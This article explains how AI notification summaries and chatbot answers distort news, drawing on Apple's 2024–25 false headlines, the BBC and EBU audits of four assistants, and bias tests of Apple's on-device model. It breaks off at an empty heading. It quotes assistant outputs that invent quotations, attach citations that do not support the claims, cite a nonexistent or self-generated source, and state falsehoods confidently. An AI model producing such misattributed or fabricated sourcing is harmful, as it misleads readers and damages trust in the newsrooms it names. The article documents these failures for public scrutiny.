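# How AI summaries and AI answers distort the news

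## How does an AI come to stand between a newsroom and its reader?

AI news summaries and answers are texts that software writes from journalism and shows to readers before the journalism or in place of it. They appear on phone lock screens, above search results, in browser side panels and in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software is a large language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce passages that plausibly follow whatever text it receives. When asked to shorten a news report, it usually produces a fair summary, but it sometimes includes a claim that the newsroom never published and would not stand behind.

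Search engines, social media feeds and news aggregators (sites that collect other publishers' stories) have long stood between newsrooms and readers, affecting which reports people come across. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are new in also changing the wording before anyone reads it. Only 7% of news consumers worldwide got news from a chatbot weekly, according to 2025 surveys cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). But the habit is growing, which raises the question of what would happen to public knowledge if a single machine rewrote most news before people read it.

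The software comes in two forms. A summarization layer shortens news that the reader was already receiving, as when a phone condenses a publisher's alerts or a browser condenses the article on the screen. An answer layer answers a question by finding documents and writing a new text from several of them, where the reader used to get a list of links. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, are an answer layer, as are AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Claude and Grok when they search the web before replying.

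### From alert to summary

An invented example shows how the two layers work. On a Tuesday, the *Harwick Courier*, a fictional local paper, reports that a judge has suspended the permit for a waste incinerator until a hearing in March. The judge called the council's air-quality study "too thin to rely on", and the operator says it will appeal. The paper sends its readers the alert "Judge halts Harwick incinerator until March hearing". By evening it has sent two more, "Police drop expenses inquiry into Mayor Dunn" and "Police arrest two over Harwick market fire". A reader who has been at work all day now has three alerts waiting.

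The phone first groups the alerts. Apple, whose version is the best documented, tells users that its devices can summarize "long or stacked notifications" and that they can switch this on or off for each app. When three alerts from one app are pending, the software summarizes all three previews and puts the result on top of that app's stack, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac*. The software therefore uses only the preview text, a line or so per story, and not the articles, where a person would look to settle a doubt.

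The model then compresses the alerts into a summary. A model that runs on a phone has to be small. Apple (2025) describes the on-device model behind its AI features as having about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. For the *Courier*'s alerts, a good summary would be "Incinerator halted until March; Dunn inquiry dropped; two arrests over fire". A bad one would be "Incinerator scrapped; police arrest Mayor Dunn over market fire". Nearly every word of the bad version comes from the paper's own alerts, but the model has combined the mayor from one story with the arrest in another and reported a temporary halt as permanent.

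Even the good summary helps the reader very little. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) suggests that a summary's value is, within limits, proportional to the difference in length between it and its source. The *Courier*'s alerts total 21 words and the good summary has 11. An alert is already a summary, and someone in the newsroom has cut what could safely go. Mostly names and qualifiers remain, so a further cut has to remove some of those.

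Finally, the phone displays the summary in the *Courier*'s stack, under the *Courier*'s name, where the paper's own words would otherwise be. In 2024 Apple put its caution, "Summary accuracy may vary based on content", in the Settings menu, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024). Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025 after the summaries had put false headlines under publishers' names. In iOS 26, the phone software released later that year, summaries are in italics and, for news apps, a subtitle identifies them as summaries by Apple Intelligence, according to 9to5Mac.

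When a reader opens an article and asks the browser for a summary, the software has an easier task because it can work from the full text. The reader can also scroll down and compare the summary with the article.

### From question to answer

Another Harwick resident, who hasn't seen the *Courier*'s report, asks an AI assistant on Thursday, "Is the Harwick incinerator going ahead?" The model's training ended before the judge ruled, so it has to search before it writes an answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation.

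The AI begins its search by rewriting her question. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The Harwick question might become "Harwick incinerator court ruling", "Harwick incinerator opening date" and "Harwick incinerator health risks". The last search would add pages about health risks to the candidates, although she did not ask about them.

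Next the system retrieves pages and ranks them. Google says its AI features rely on the ranking systems of ordinary Search and can show a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet. Suppose the top pages are a regional broadcaster's rewrite of the *Courier* story under the headline "Judge blocks incinerator", a council press release from last year that promises an autumn opening, and a campaign group's page about toxic emissions. The *Courier*'s own story ranks too low for the system to use.

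The model uses these pages to write: "No. A judge has blocked the Harwick incinerator, which was due to open this autumn, because of its toxic emissions." The answer is fluent, but the reason it gives is false. The judge found fault with a study and made no finding about emissions. The model took "blocked" from the broadcaster's headline, the opening date from a press release that may have been out of date before the ruling, and the reason from the campaigners. The answer could be wrong even if none of the pages contained an error.

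Finally, the system attaches citations, which are links meant to let the reader check its claims. They are useful if she follows them, but their presence is weak evidence that the answer is right. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting and found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its responses, and ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% and ranked fifth. A link may also not lead to a useful source. In 2025, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to a shared Gemini chat, which was another of its own answers.

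People who read AI summaries in search results may not have chosen to see them. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the feature off, though they can use a filter to see only links, and that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". The reader of a bad notification summary can tap it and land on the *Courier*'s own report, but the woman who asked the assistant may never learn that the *Courier* covered the case.

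### Kinds of distortion

A distortion is any difference between what a news report said and what the AI text conveys that would mislead a reader. The comparison is with the report, so an assistant that accurately relays a newspaper's mistake has spread an error without distorting anything. Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm, so an omission counts as a distortion only if it would mislead a reader.

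*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service broadcasters, is the fullest catalogue of how AI assistants fail when they answer questions about the news. It sorts the failures into 38 types, with examples from answers that journalists at 22 broadcasters evaluated in June and July 2025. Most of the failures fit into eight broader kinds. The examples below all come from the toolkit, and the products have changed since.

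| Kind of distortion | What the source contained | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Seven cases of bird flu in the UK | Seven cases "in the UK and Europe" (ChatGPT) |
| Altered quotation | The European Parliament's statement that EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" | A quotation in which the criteria "remain unmet" (Perplexity) |
| Outdated fact given as current | A 2023 article from before Sweden joined NATO | NATO has 30 members, when it had 32 (Copilot) |
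| Opinion given as fact | An interview in which a Czech politician praised NATO | NATO offers "the best security guarantees in modern history" (Copilot) |
| Added slant | A Belgian broadcaster's reporting on Donald Trump's tariffs | Trump's methods were "simplistic, even flawed", words the broadcaster had not used (ChatGPT) |
| Wrong attribution | A Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" | The same words, credited to President Zelensky (ChatGPT) |
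| Missing context | 219 extreme weather events, only 29 of them with enough data to judge; climate change had intensified 25 | Climate change intensified 25 of 219 events (ChatGPT) |
| Omission of a source | No source given | The names of five of Vladimir Putin's children (Perplexity) |

The weather example shows how a check of individual facts can miss a distortion. Both numbers in ChatGPT's sentence are correct, but a reader would conclude that climate change had worsened about one event in nine, when it had worsened roughly six in seven of the events that scientists could assess. In the NATO answer, Copilot relayed its source accurately, but the source was out of date. Evaluators picked these cases because they were clear, so the examples show that each kind of distortion happens, but not how often.

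### What the *Courier* has and the software lacks

The *Courier*'s editor is named on its website and answers for what the paper prints. Part of her job is to decide when to leave out true information. In one of the toolkit's cases, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian criminal trial. Norwegian outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age, and under the country's press code, reports on family disputes or court cases of this sort should not as a rule identify children. A fact-check would not have caught the problem, because the name was correct. Yezza and colleagues note that an assistant's answers "involve no direct human editorial oversight", and say this is why readers need sources they can check.

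The paper can also correct itself. If the *Courier* had written "scrapped" where the judge said "suspended", the court or the operator would complain, the editor would amend the article and add a note, and everyone who opened it afterwards would see the corrected version. An AI answer goes to one person at one moment, and a later correction to the *Courier*'s page doesn't reach someone who has already read the answer. The technology companies do take complaints. In January 2025 Apple encouraged users to report "an unexpected notification summary", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). But a reader who has seen only the summary has no particular reason to suspect an error.

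The *Courier*'s article stays at one address with a date on it, so people who disagree about it are at least disagreeing about the same text. Assistants give different people different texts. When asked in 2025 whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Canada's French-language public broadcaster that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian public broadcaster that his main target was the European Union. Assistants can also cast doubt on a newsroom's own record. Gemini cited articles by NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, at addresses that had never existed, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed its coverage of a polarizing subject.

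### The human baseline

Newsrooms also distort the news. Headline writers overstate, and aggregators separate stories from the pages that explained them. One of the altered quotations in the toolkit seems to have begun with journalists. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war", and the evaluator noted that several news outlets had already reported him denouncing a "stupid" trade war. Some newsrooms also use AI themselves. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-written, mostly without disclosure. A fair test of AI summaries and answers would therefore compare them with the editing that readers already get, but few studies have done this directly.

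*Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) had volunteers choose between human and machine summaries of Norwegian news articles. They preferred the human summary in 138 of 146 comparisons, and some of the machine summaries contained invented quotations. However, the models were small open ones, well behind current commercial products, and the volunteers were stating a preference rather than counting errors.

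Xia and colleagues had far more material, and their results are more favourable to the machines. They compared 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets with summaries produced by the browsers Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In an average summary, only 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article, although another 14.7% contained something the article did not confirm. The summaries were also calmer than the articles. About 31% of ideologically slanted articles got a neutral summary, while only 2.6% of neutral articles got a slanted one. The summaries removed anger and clickbait even more often than slant. A language model made most of these judgements, and human coders checked its reliability. The study compared each summary only with its own article, so it does not show whether a human editor with the same word limit would have made fewer mistakes.

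Calmer summaries also aren't clearly better. If the *Courier* runs a furious column against the incinerator and the browser reduces it to an even-toned list of considerations, the reader gets a wrong idea of what the paper published. That is a distortion even if every sentence on the list is accurate. The browsers toned down some opinions more often than others, giving more neutral summaries to 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans and to 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect differences in how the original articles express the two attitudes.

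## What went wrong with Apple's news notification summaries?

Apple's notification summaries were based only on news alerts, while the browsers in that comparison shortened whole articles. About three months after their release, Apple's summaries had put enough false headlines on people's phones that the company stopped summarizing news.

The summaries were part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple released in the United States in October 2024, according to Startup Daily's *Apple pulled its news AI after it went rogue*. They reached British users on 11 December, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. Only newer devices could produce them, which among phones meant the iPhone 16 range and the two Pro models of the iPhone 15.

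### Eight weeks of false headlines

On 21 November 2024 a phone grouped three unrelated alerts from the New York Times app and summarized them as "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, but he had not been arrested. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the American investigative site ProPublica, pointed out the mistake on the social network Bluesky. The BBC reported on it some three weeks later but could not independently verify the screenshot of the summary, and the New York Times declined to comment.

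In the week of the British launch, Apple's feature had already shown some BBC readers the headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple on 13 December, according to ChannelNews' *Apple's AI-Powered Notification Summary Feature "Threatening Journalism"*. Apple declined to comment publicly and took more than three weeks to respond.

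The BBC had asked Apple to fix the problem. CNN's Reilly reports in *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports* that the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) went further the following Wednesday and asked Apple to remove the feature. RSF argued that the technology was "too immature to produce reliable information" and should not be on the market for this purpose. Two bad headlines were weak evidence for such a broad claim, but more soon followed.

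On Friday 3 January 2025, some users of the BBC News app saw a notification summary that said "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final the night before and would not play the final until that evening. Within hours, some users of the BBC Sport app saw a summary that said "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the original alert seems to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. The Nadal summary also correctly said that Littler had yet to play Michael van Gerwen in the final, which contradicted the earlier summary, though both appeared under the BBC's name.

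Apple first responded on Monday 6 January. It said that the features were still in beta, a test version, and that it was continuously improving them. Its one specific promise was a software update "in the coming weeks" that would make it clearer when a text was Apple's summary, as MacRumors reported. Another inaccurate summary of a New York Times story seems to have gone out the same day, this one about the anniversary of the Capitol riot.

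The promise of a label didn't satisfy the critics. Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology desk, said the label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to work out for themselves whether a headline was true. On 8 January, the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), the main British journalists' union, called on Apple to remove the feature, according to MLex's *Apple must remove AI news feature over misinformation, UK journalists’ union says* (2025). Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, told the BBC that the product was "clearly not ready".

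Berthier's objection is a good one, because a label shows readers whom to blame for a false headline but doesn't help them recognise one. Phone owners could turn off the summaries, but the newsrooms whose names appeared above them could not. One writer, quoted in Tsai's (2025) round-up of the debate, proposed that Apple let all apps, or at least news apps, opt out of AI summaries. The technology blogger John Gruber, quoted in the same round-up, agreed with Apple's decision not to offer developers that choice.

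On 15 January Geoffrey Fowler, the *Washington Post*'s technology columnist, posted Apple's AI summary of his own paper's alerts. In the post, which TapSmart reproduces, he complained that the AI had got "every fact wrong" and that it was "wildly irresponsible" to keep summarizing news. The next day Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported. People testing iOS 18.3, the next version of the iPhone's software, got the change first.

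Apple suspended the summaries for a whole category of apps. The category included the BBC, CNN, the *New York Times* and Apple's own News app, but also Disney+, YouTube and GarageBand, Apple's music-making program, according to iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta*. GarageBand's notifications therefore lost their summaries, while a newspaper's emailed bulletin could presumably still get one because it arrived through a mail app.

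### From a court appearance to a shooting

The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* printed the accurate Mangione alert above Apple's four-word AI summary. The original alert began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to mention his fight against extradition to New York.

| | The BBC's alert | Apple's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Latest event | An outburst outside a court | A shooting |
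| Person shot | A chief executive | Mangione |
| Mangione's part in the shooting | Suspect | Gunman and victim |

The summary mentioned the right man and the shooting but misstated how they were related. The phrase "CEO shooting suspect", which is typical of headlines, has three nouns and no verb or preposition to connect them. Readers who have followed the case know that the CEO is the victim, that the shooting is in the past and that a suspect has not been proved guilty. A model that turns the phrase into a sentence has to add a verb and specify who did what to whom, and Apple's model got this wrong. This explanation is inferred from comparing the two texts, because Apple has not publicly explained how the model produced its wording.

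The same kind of loss explains two of the other errors. The software dropped "warrant" from a story about an arrest warrant for Netanyahu, and "semi-final" from a story about Littler's semi-final win. Without those words, the summaries overstated what the newsrooms had published.

One likely cause is the model's small size. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that, as he understood it, Apple's small on-device model generated the summaries. However, Apple had fine-tuned its models, or given them extra training, for particular jobs, including summarizing notifications.

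The shortness of the alerts may also explain the errors, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* calls it the basic problem. According to the German technology site, the only solution is to let Apple Intelligence fetch more detail from the apps or follow the links in their alerts, which would be hard to combine with Apple's emphasis on data protection. But the Mangione alert already contained everything needed for a correct summary, such as "Mangione outburst outside court", which is just as short as the false headline. More context might have helped with the Brazilian tennis player if the original alert left out his name, because the model may then have filled the gap with a more famous one.

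The feature also suits some kinds of notification better than others. Apple explains the summaries to Mac users with the example of a busy group chat. Twenty messages about where to have dinner can reasonably become one line because they belong to one conversation, but three news alerts usually have nothing in common except the publisher. The writer Tsai quotes therefore suggested that Apple handle related messages and unrelated headlines differently. That would be a sensible precaution, but it might not have prevented the best-known errors. The false claims about Mangione, Netanyahu and Littler could each have come from shortening a single story without mixing it with another.

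Later tests suggest that the model tends to decide who did what even when the text doesn't make it clear. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published by the non-profit AI Forensics in February 2026, tested the model that runs on Apple's devices. It included 70,000 short work scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person, as in the invented sentence "The doctor thanked the nurse because she had stayed late". A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. In 77% of cases the model assigned the pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 ambiguous social scenarios, it invented an association between a person and a description 15% of the time.

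Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third the size, did this in only 6% of cases. Small size alone can't explain the inventions, so how a company trains its model must matter too. The researchers reached Apple's model through the tools Apple offers app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. They made their texts ambiguous on purpose, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* points out. The percentages therefore show how the model handles unclear text, and would be a poor estimate of how often it distorts an ordinary news alert.

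AI Forensics also ran 200 generated news stories through the model to see how often it would mention the main character's ethnicity. It did so in 53% of summaries when the character was white, 64% when the character was Black and more than 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Editors decide whether a person's ethnicity belongs in a headline, and many newsrooms have rules about it. Summaries that mention ethnicity more often for some groups than for others override those rules, even if everything they state is true.

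### A false headline under a real newsroom's name

The phone showed the claim that Mangione had shot himself as a notification from BBC News, to people who had installed the BBC's app because they trusted the BBC. If a stranger had posted the same claim online, most people would have wanted to know the source. According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, the only sign of Apple's involvement was a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text. Nothing in the icon indicates that a machine has rewritten the words beside it.

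Readers who recognised the accurate items in a summary had more reason to believe the false one. The other two items in the Mangione notification, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, and so were the items that accompanied the false report of Littler's victory.

Newsrooms also took the blame for summaries they had not written. The phone composed each summary after the alert arrived, so the publisher could neither see it nor stop it. Berthier described false information "attributed to a media outlet" as a blow to that outlet's credibility. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* made the similar point that Apple was harming news organisations by showing false headlines next to their logos. The BBC was an interested party, since it was both the leading complainant and the source of much of the reporting. But Apple did not publicly dispute any of the examples,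 and the suspension is hard to explain if the company thought the examples were fabricated.

Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarize headlines without human review. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, likewise told the BBC that human oversight was the only way firms could guarantee that models would not make things up. It is hard to see how Apple could have followed this advice with the feature as it stood, because an editor who can check one headline sent to a million people cannot check a million different summaries, each written on a private phone just before its owner reads it.

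This also explains why nobody outside Apple could count the errors. The BBC thought that most people's summaries were probably unique, because they depended on the device and on which alerts were waiting. Users of its sport app also follow different sports, so they receive different alerts. When a screenshot of a false headline appeared, a newsroom couldn't tell how many people had seen the same words. It also couldn't reproduce the error without a similar phone and the same alerts.

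The public evidence therefore consists mainly of screenshots, which make the feature look worse than it was because people share absurd mistakes and ignore accurate summaries. But screenshots can also miss plausible mistakes that nobody noticed. According to Classic FM, one summary led readers of the *Telegraph* to believe that the prime minister had changed his position on inheritance tax for farmers and now backed them. Politicians do reverse themselves, so someone who saw that summary could have believed it for days.

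Apple had the best chance of measuring the problem, since users could report a bad summary from their phones, but it did not reveal how many reports it received. Google also gave no count in May 2024, when it described errors in its AI Overviews, such as advice to put glue on pizza, as "isolated examples". Without a count, outsiders could not check that description. Screenshots do show that Apple's problem recurred across several newsrooms. Journalists and readers found false summaries of alerts from the BBC, Sky News, the *Telegraph*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

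### The return of news summaries

Apple brought the feature back in July 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26, and released it to the public that autumn. By then, Apple had changed how the phone labels summaries and how users can opt out of them.

| Software | News summaries | Marking on a summary | Control added for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.1, autumn 2024 | Available | Small icon | On or off for each app, in Settings |
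| iOS 18.3, early 2025 | Suspended | Italics, for the apps that still had summaries | An option to turn summaries off from the notification itself |
| iOS 26, autumn 2025 | Available again | Italics and the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | A one-time choice to continue or turn off summaries for a news app |

Apple's warnings also became more direct. In iOS 18.3, Apple acknowledged on the screen introducing the feature that it would "occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning" of a notification, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. In iOS 26, users choose which of three groups of apps to summarize, and only the news and entertainment group carries a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification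 summaries for news in iOS 26* calls the warning a bad sign for a feature that depends on accuracy.

The red text disappears once the user has finished with that screen. The line naming Apple Intelligence stays on every news summary, while the question of whether to continue appears only until the user answers it, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. The permanent label addresses the complaint about false attribution fairly well, because a reader can now see that the BBC did not write the words. It does much less about false content, because a person who glances at a lock screen to save time is unlikely to open three articles to verify one line.

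The BBC had asked Apple not to reactivate the summaries, according to heise online. RSF had said in January that they should stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, and Apple concedes in its warning that the risk remains. RSF's condition was too strict, since human headline writers couldn't meet it either. A more reasonable test would be whether the summaries are now wrong rarely enough to be worth the few seconds they save. Applying that test would require knowing their error rate.

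The examples people have shared since the relaunch are milder than those from the first winter. During the test period in 2025, Apple's software summarized five items from Apple News as "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Heise online judged every point true but found that the whole made little sense. In spring 2026 users complained of invented words, though not in news alerts. *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (kltechs, 2026) reports "imbixtent light rain" in a weather app's summary, "tranqued" in an email summary, and "stricively" in place of "strictly". Such words are embarrassing but mostly harmless, because anyone can see that they are mistakes. A few shared screenshots are still as poor a sample as they were in 2024, so they can't show that serious errors have stopped.

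Apple has since replaced the underlying models with a new generation, which it developed with Google and presented in June 2026. Two of the new models run on the device. One still has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, and needs Apple's most capable chips. Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, writes that the AI summarizing notifications in iOS 27 is "genuinely capable", but she was writing for a company that sells notification software, in July, about two months before the planned release. Apple's newsroom lists major software updates on 14 September.

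Apple's own evidence is more useful, although it doesn't concern news. Its graders compared answers from the new 3-billion-parameter model and its 2025 predecessor on general text tasks. They preferred the new model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the old model's on 23.3%, with no clear winner on the rest. Apple's published results for particular features cover synthetic voices and dictation, but not notification summaries. Even a preference score for summaries would be a weak guide to accuracy, because a grader can prefer one summary to another when both are false.

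## What did the BBC and EBU studies find?

AI assistants are easier to test than Apple's summaries because anyone can ask them the same questions, save the answers and show them to people who know the subject. The BBC did this in December 2024 and found a serious fault in 51% of the answers. In 2025 it repeated the test with the EBU and broadcasters from 18 countries, and 45% of the answers had at least one serious fault. These faults could be of any kind, and the most common was a problem with sources, so news reports have been wrong to present the 45% as the share of answers that misrepresent the news.

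### The BBC's first test

Tobitt reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025) that the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC usually blocks AI companies from its website, but it lifted the block for the test, so the assistants could reach its articles. The BBC's own news story described the task as summarizing 100 stories. That makes it sound easier than it was, because the assistants first had to find the right story to answer each question.

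BBC journalists with expertise in each subject rated 362 answers. They found a "significant issue", the most serious rating, in 51% of the answers and at least a minor problem in about nine in ten. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error, such as a wrong number or date. Sixty-two answers quoted BBC articles, and the journalists found eight quotations that differed from the article or did not appear in it, which gives the 13% the BBC reported. Because this sample is small, three more bad quotations would have raised the rate to almost 18%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best, with just over 40%.

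Some of the errors could have affected what people did. Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's public health service, advises smokers who want to quit to use methods other than vaping, but the NHS recommends vaping as a way to quit. Few readers would notice some of the other errors. Copilot wrote that Gisèle Pelicot, the survivor in a French mass rape case, discovered the crimes through blackouts and memory loss, but she learned of them when police showed her videos. Gemini wrote that each person must decide whether the nurse Lucy Letby is innocent or guilty, though a court had convicted her.

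Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, "but perhaps not as high as we found". The BBC had run its test alone and in one language, so it organised a larger test with the EBU to find out whether other countries had the same problem.

### Twenty-two broadcasters and thirty questions

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the larger test. Twenty-two public service broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They all used the same 30 core questions, which the organisers took from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose questions on topics most of the broadcasters had covered. They did not select for difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

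Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the four assistants, using default settings and a new chat for each question. Finland's Yle did this in Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760. Evaluators rated 2,709 of these, and the rest went unrated because of refusals, technical failures and evaluator absences. Some broadcasters also asked "custom" questions about local stories, but the EBU left those out of its main figures.

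The journalists judged each answer on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialization (adding a point of view that was not in the cited source). They rated an accuracy issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and recorded smaller errors as "some issues". An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue. The 45% figure covers answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. With minor issues included, the share was 81%.

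| Share of answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Facts | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Direct quotations, among answers that had any | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
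| Editorialization, among answers using the broadcaster's content | 3% | 4% | 7% | 11% | 6% |

The EBU's figure of 20% for accuracy problems combines false facts with faulty quotations. The four assistants hardly differ on that measure, ranging from 18% to 22%. The EBU's appendix gives separate counts for facts and quotations, which show that Gemini got its facts wrong least often, although it did worst overall. Copilot most often left out necessary context, probably because its answers were the shortest, according to Sweden's SVT.

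Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

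Other answers got the order of events wrong. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The journalist who rated the answer thought the error was unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint if the BBC had published it.

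Sourcing problems took several forms besides missing links. When Switzerland's SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the numbers in its detailed answer were in neither of the cited sources. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". Assistants also wrongly told some broadcasters that they had published nothing on a subject. ChatGPT told Germany's ZDF this about the World Cup, and ZDF worried that the reply would harm its reputation.

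### The hardest and easiest questions

The EBU also ranked the core questions by how often the answers had a significant issue, leaving out sourcing to focus on what the answers said.

| Most often faulty | Share | Least often faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
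| Reasons for the American bombing of Yemen | 46% | Reasons two NASA astronauts got stuck in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's reasons for not wearing suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reasons for wanting Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is getting better | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

Most of the easier questions have short or settled answers. The harder ones involve changing figures, long chains of events or judgements that people disagree about.

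The Myanmar question shows how an assistant can mislead with a number from a reliable source. Just after the earthquake, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity later gave this range to Italy's Rai and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". A reader would think the range was a count awaiting confirmation, but it was an early forecast with a 65% chance of being wrong, according to the model.

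On the Orbán question, Gemini told SVT that critics of Hungary's leader, "including SVT", believed he had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, which has a duty to be impartial, had reported such criticism but had not endorsed it.

Even an easy question could produce a bad answer. Two NASA astronauts spent just over nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When Yle asked Gemini why, it denied that any astronauts had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave Portugal's RTP a very similar answer.

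### Satire as evidence

On 4 June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, referring to a gesture he made at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration. Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had. It based this on a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", which describes Musk as having "quite an erection in his right arm". Gemini gave the segment's title, so a listener who knew the program might have guessed, but it didn't identify the remark as a joke.

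A reader who tried to check the answer would have been more confused, because the link beside the Radio France material opened a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini had also made minor changes to the joke. Radio France's transcript has "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »", roughly "it wasn't a 'Nazi hello'", and Gemini changed the tense and added "non, non" to the end.

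Gemini then wrote that the gesture was one of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracy theorist communities. It credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credits "some media outlets" and refers to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so a reader who followed these references would still not know whose opinion it was.

The answer also omitted context that a reader would need to judge the question. Radio France's evaluator objected that Gemini was passing on false information under the broadcaster's name. An answer with this many faults counts once towards the 45%, the same as an accurate answer whose only fault is a missing link.

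### Invented quotations about a bin strike

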